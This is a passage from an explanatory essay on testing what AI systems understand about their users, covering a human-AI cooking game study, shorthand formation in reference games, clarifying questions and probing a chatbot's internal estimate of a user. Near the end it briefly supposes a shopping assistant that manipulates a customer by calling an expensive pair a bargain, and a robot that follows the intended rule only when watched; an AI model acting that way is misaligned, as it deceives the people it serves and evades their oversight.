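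Asking people whether they understand a system is a weaker test. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how such self-reports relate to performance. Theory of mind is the capacity for mindreading, and it is mutual when both sides have it. Participants played a game in which they made burgers in a shared kitchen with an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a language model. In one version, the model regularly reviewed the game and wrote a short description of the person's habits, which the agent used to adjust its behaviour. The other version lacked this step.

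Each person played three games with each version without being told how the versions differed. The researchers also divided people into four groups by who could send messages. They recruited 80 people and kept 68 after excluding incomplete or inactive sessions. The table gives the average of each person's best score.

| Who could send messages | Without descriptions of the person | With descriptions of the person |
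|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| The person only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| The agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The descriptions made no significant difference to the score. But people felt that the agent with descriptions understood them better (a standardised difference of 0.34), and they reported understanding it slightly better themselves (0.18).

Most participants said they judged whether the agent understood them by how well it coordinated with them, such as whether it avoided repeating what they were already doing. Good coordination is a reasonable clue to understanding, but a good convention would also produce it. The researchers didn't report comparing the agent's descriptions with what people had intended, so participants' sense of being understood could have been partly mistaken.

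Messages did not help, and teams did worst when both sides could send them. Reading and clicking took attention away from the cooking, and most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game. This may only apply to fast tasks, since someone planning a holiday with a chatbot has time to explain herself.

The descriptions may also have been less useful than the researchers assumed. In a trial with a fixed software partner, the agent averaged 136 points with the descriptions and 115.5 without them. Each average comes from ten games, and a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.12, although Zhang and colleagues call the result conclusive.

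A system can also try to infer what people think of it. Wang and Goel describe a virtual teaching assistant that answered questions in an online class of about 376 students for ten weeks. The students regularly rated how intelligent, likeable and humanlike it was. These ratings were related to features of the students' questions; for example, wordier questions went with lower ratings and more readable ones with higher ratings. The analysis concerned the class as a whole, so it doesn't show that the assistant could infer an individual student's opinion of it.

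Asking a system for a prediction provides more evidence than asking it to explain itself. Testers can compare a prediction with what happens next, but the system's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its behaviour.

### Shorthand and clarifying questions

People who repeatedly talk about the same things develop shorthand. Psychologists study this with reference games, in which one person describes a picture so that a partner can pick it out from several. The pictures are often tangrams, abstract figures made of geometric pieces. In the first round, a player might say "the one that looks like someone kneeling with their arms out". A few rounds later, "the kneeler" is enough. The name is a convention because a different one, such as "the waiter", might have worked just as well.

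A shared list of names should not help partners describe a figure they haven't discussed, but a shared way of seeing the figures might. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) reports an experiment with 151 pairs of people, who described one set of tangrams before and after playing the game with a different set. The conventions they formed generalised to figures they hadn't discussed during the game, but within the game itself they improved specifically on the figures they had already talked about. Their shorthand seems to have included both labels for particular figures and something more general.

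Language models can also learn to form shorthand with people. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes a method that trains a model in simulated games and rewards it for being understood and for using few words. When models trained this way described photographs and tangrams to people, they communicated more successfully and more briefly as the games went on. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) aims to give a general-purpose language model the same ability, in conditions closer to everyday use.

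Growing success with fewer words shows that a model and a person have formed a convention. To test whether they share more, researchers could repeat the experiment with the 151 pairs but replace one member of each pair with a model. If the model called a new figure "the kneeler's brother" and the person picked the right one, they would have extended their shorthand in the same way. A failure would suggest that they had matched labels to pictures without agreeing on what the labels described, though the new figure could also have been hard to describe.

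A chatbot can also ask what a person means. Suppose a man writes on a Wednesday, "Book a table for next Friday". He could mean the Friday in two days or the one in nine. A chatbot that books without asking may guess correctly, but it will eventually book the wrong Friday for someone. Asking about every request would prevent this mistake but annoy people whose requests are already clear, such as "tomorrow at eight".

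The number of questions a chatbot asks is a poor measure of how well it understands people. A better test would use pairs of similar requests containing an ambiguous phrase, such as "next Friday". In one request, the two plausible readings would lead to different bookings, and in the other, the difference wouldn't matter. The chatbot passes if it asks what the user means only in the first case, and applies the answer the next time the user says "next Friday". If it asks the same question every week, it resolves each misunderstanding without learning what the user means.

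### Looking at the user model

All of these tests infer what a machine has learned from its behaviour, but researchers can sometimes look for its estimate of the user directly. Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of their Overcooked agent to recognise whether its AI partner was a beginner, intermediate or expert. The classifier became more accurate as a game went on, presumably because the agent had seen more of its partner. When they applied it to games with people, those it classed as experts reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though its labels matched reported experience only loosely.

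The agent's behaviour also varied with its partner's skill. In one kitchen, when paired with an expert, it tended to drop its onion in the nearest pot, apparently because the expert would reliably finish that soup. With a beginner, it more often used the other pot, where its own onion would complete a soup.

Engineers could use the same technique to show people a chatbot's estimate of them. They would train a probe, like the one for the Othello model, on conversations with people whose characteristics they know. A panel next to the chat might then show that the model probably takes the user for a beginner at programming. If she is an expert, she could move a slider to correct it, and the software would change the model's internal activity from h to

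h′ = h + k × v

where v is the direction that separates conversations with experts from conversations with beginners, and k is the size of the correction. This could save her from having to work out what the chatbot believes from the tone of its answers.

The slider also tests whether the model uses the estimate, because it changes the model's activity and not only the label on the panel. If the answers become more technical after the correction, the model's activity in that direction affects them. If they don't change, the panel may be showing an estimate that the model doesn't use to produce the answer, or the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

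The burger-making agent wrote its descriptions of people in plain English, so anyone could read its estimates. To test the descriptions' effect, the researchers ran the agent without them. Including them raised the agent's share of the work by only about two percentage points. A detailed and plausible description of a person can therefore have little influence on how a system treats her.

People may also fail to notice when an estimate is wrong. Wang and Goel cite research in which people believed AI systems were better than humans at reading emotions and personalities. Someone who sees "anxious about money" on a panel might decide that the system has detected something she had missed, so her agreement would be poor evidence that the estimate was right. She is a much better judge of facts such as her experience with programming.

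An accurate estimate of what a person wants doesn't show that the system shares the person's goals. A shopping assistant can correctly estimate that a customer wants cheap shoes and use that estimate to decide which expensive pair to call a bargain. Inspection can show whether the estimate is right, but finding out how the system uses it still requires the test with rival goals.

### What remains after every test

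The robot that put the butter in the fridge may have been following a third rule, "anything that feels cold goes in the fridge". If all three rules were equally likely at first, the butter test leaves the intended rule and the cold-to-the-touch rule at about 49% each, and the blue-bag rule at under 3%. The owner could test between the two likelier rules by letting the butter warm up on the way home. But even if the robot put the warm butter in the fridge, it might be following the intended rule only when she is in the kitchen.

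Any finite set of trials leaves some situations untested, so she can always think of another rule that fits the results so far but differs in those situations. Testing more of the same groceries still lets her put an upper limit on how often the robot makes mistakes with them. If it handles 300 randomly chosen items correctly, she can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, since a robot with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. This limit doesn't apply to medicines that have to stay cold if none were among the 300.

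Some of the rival rules also matter more than others. A robot that sometimes refrigerates a jar of honey does little harm, while one that leaves insulin in a cupboard could be dangerous. The owner should start with the rules whose failures would do the most harm, even if they seem unlikely. Her results also apply only to the robot she tested. If it keeps learning from her, or she begins to pack the bags differently to suit it, either may come to depend on a new pattern that the earlier tests didn't cover.
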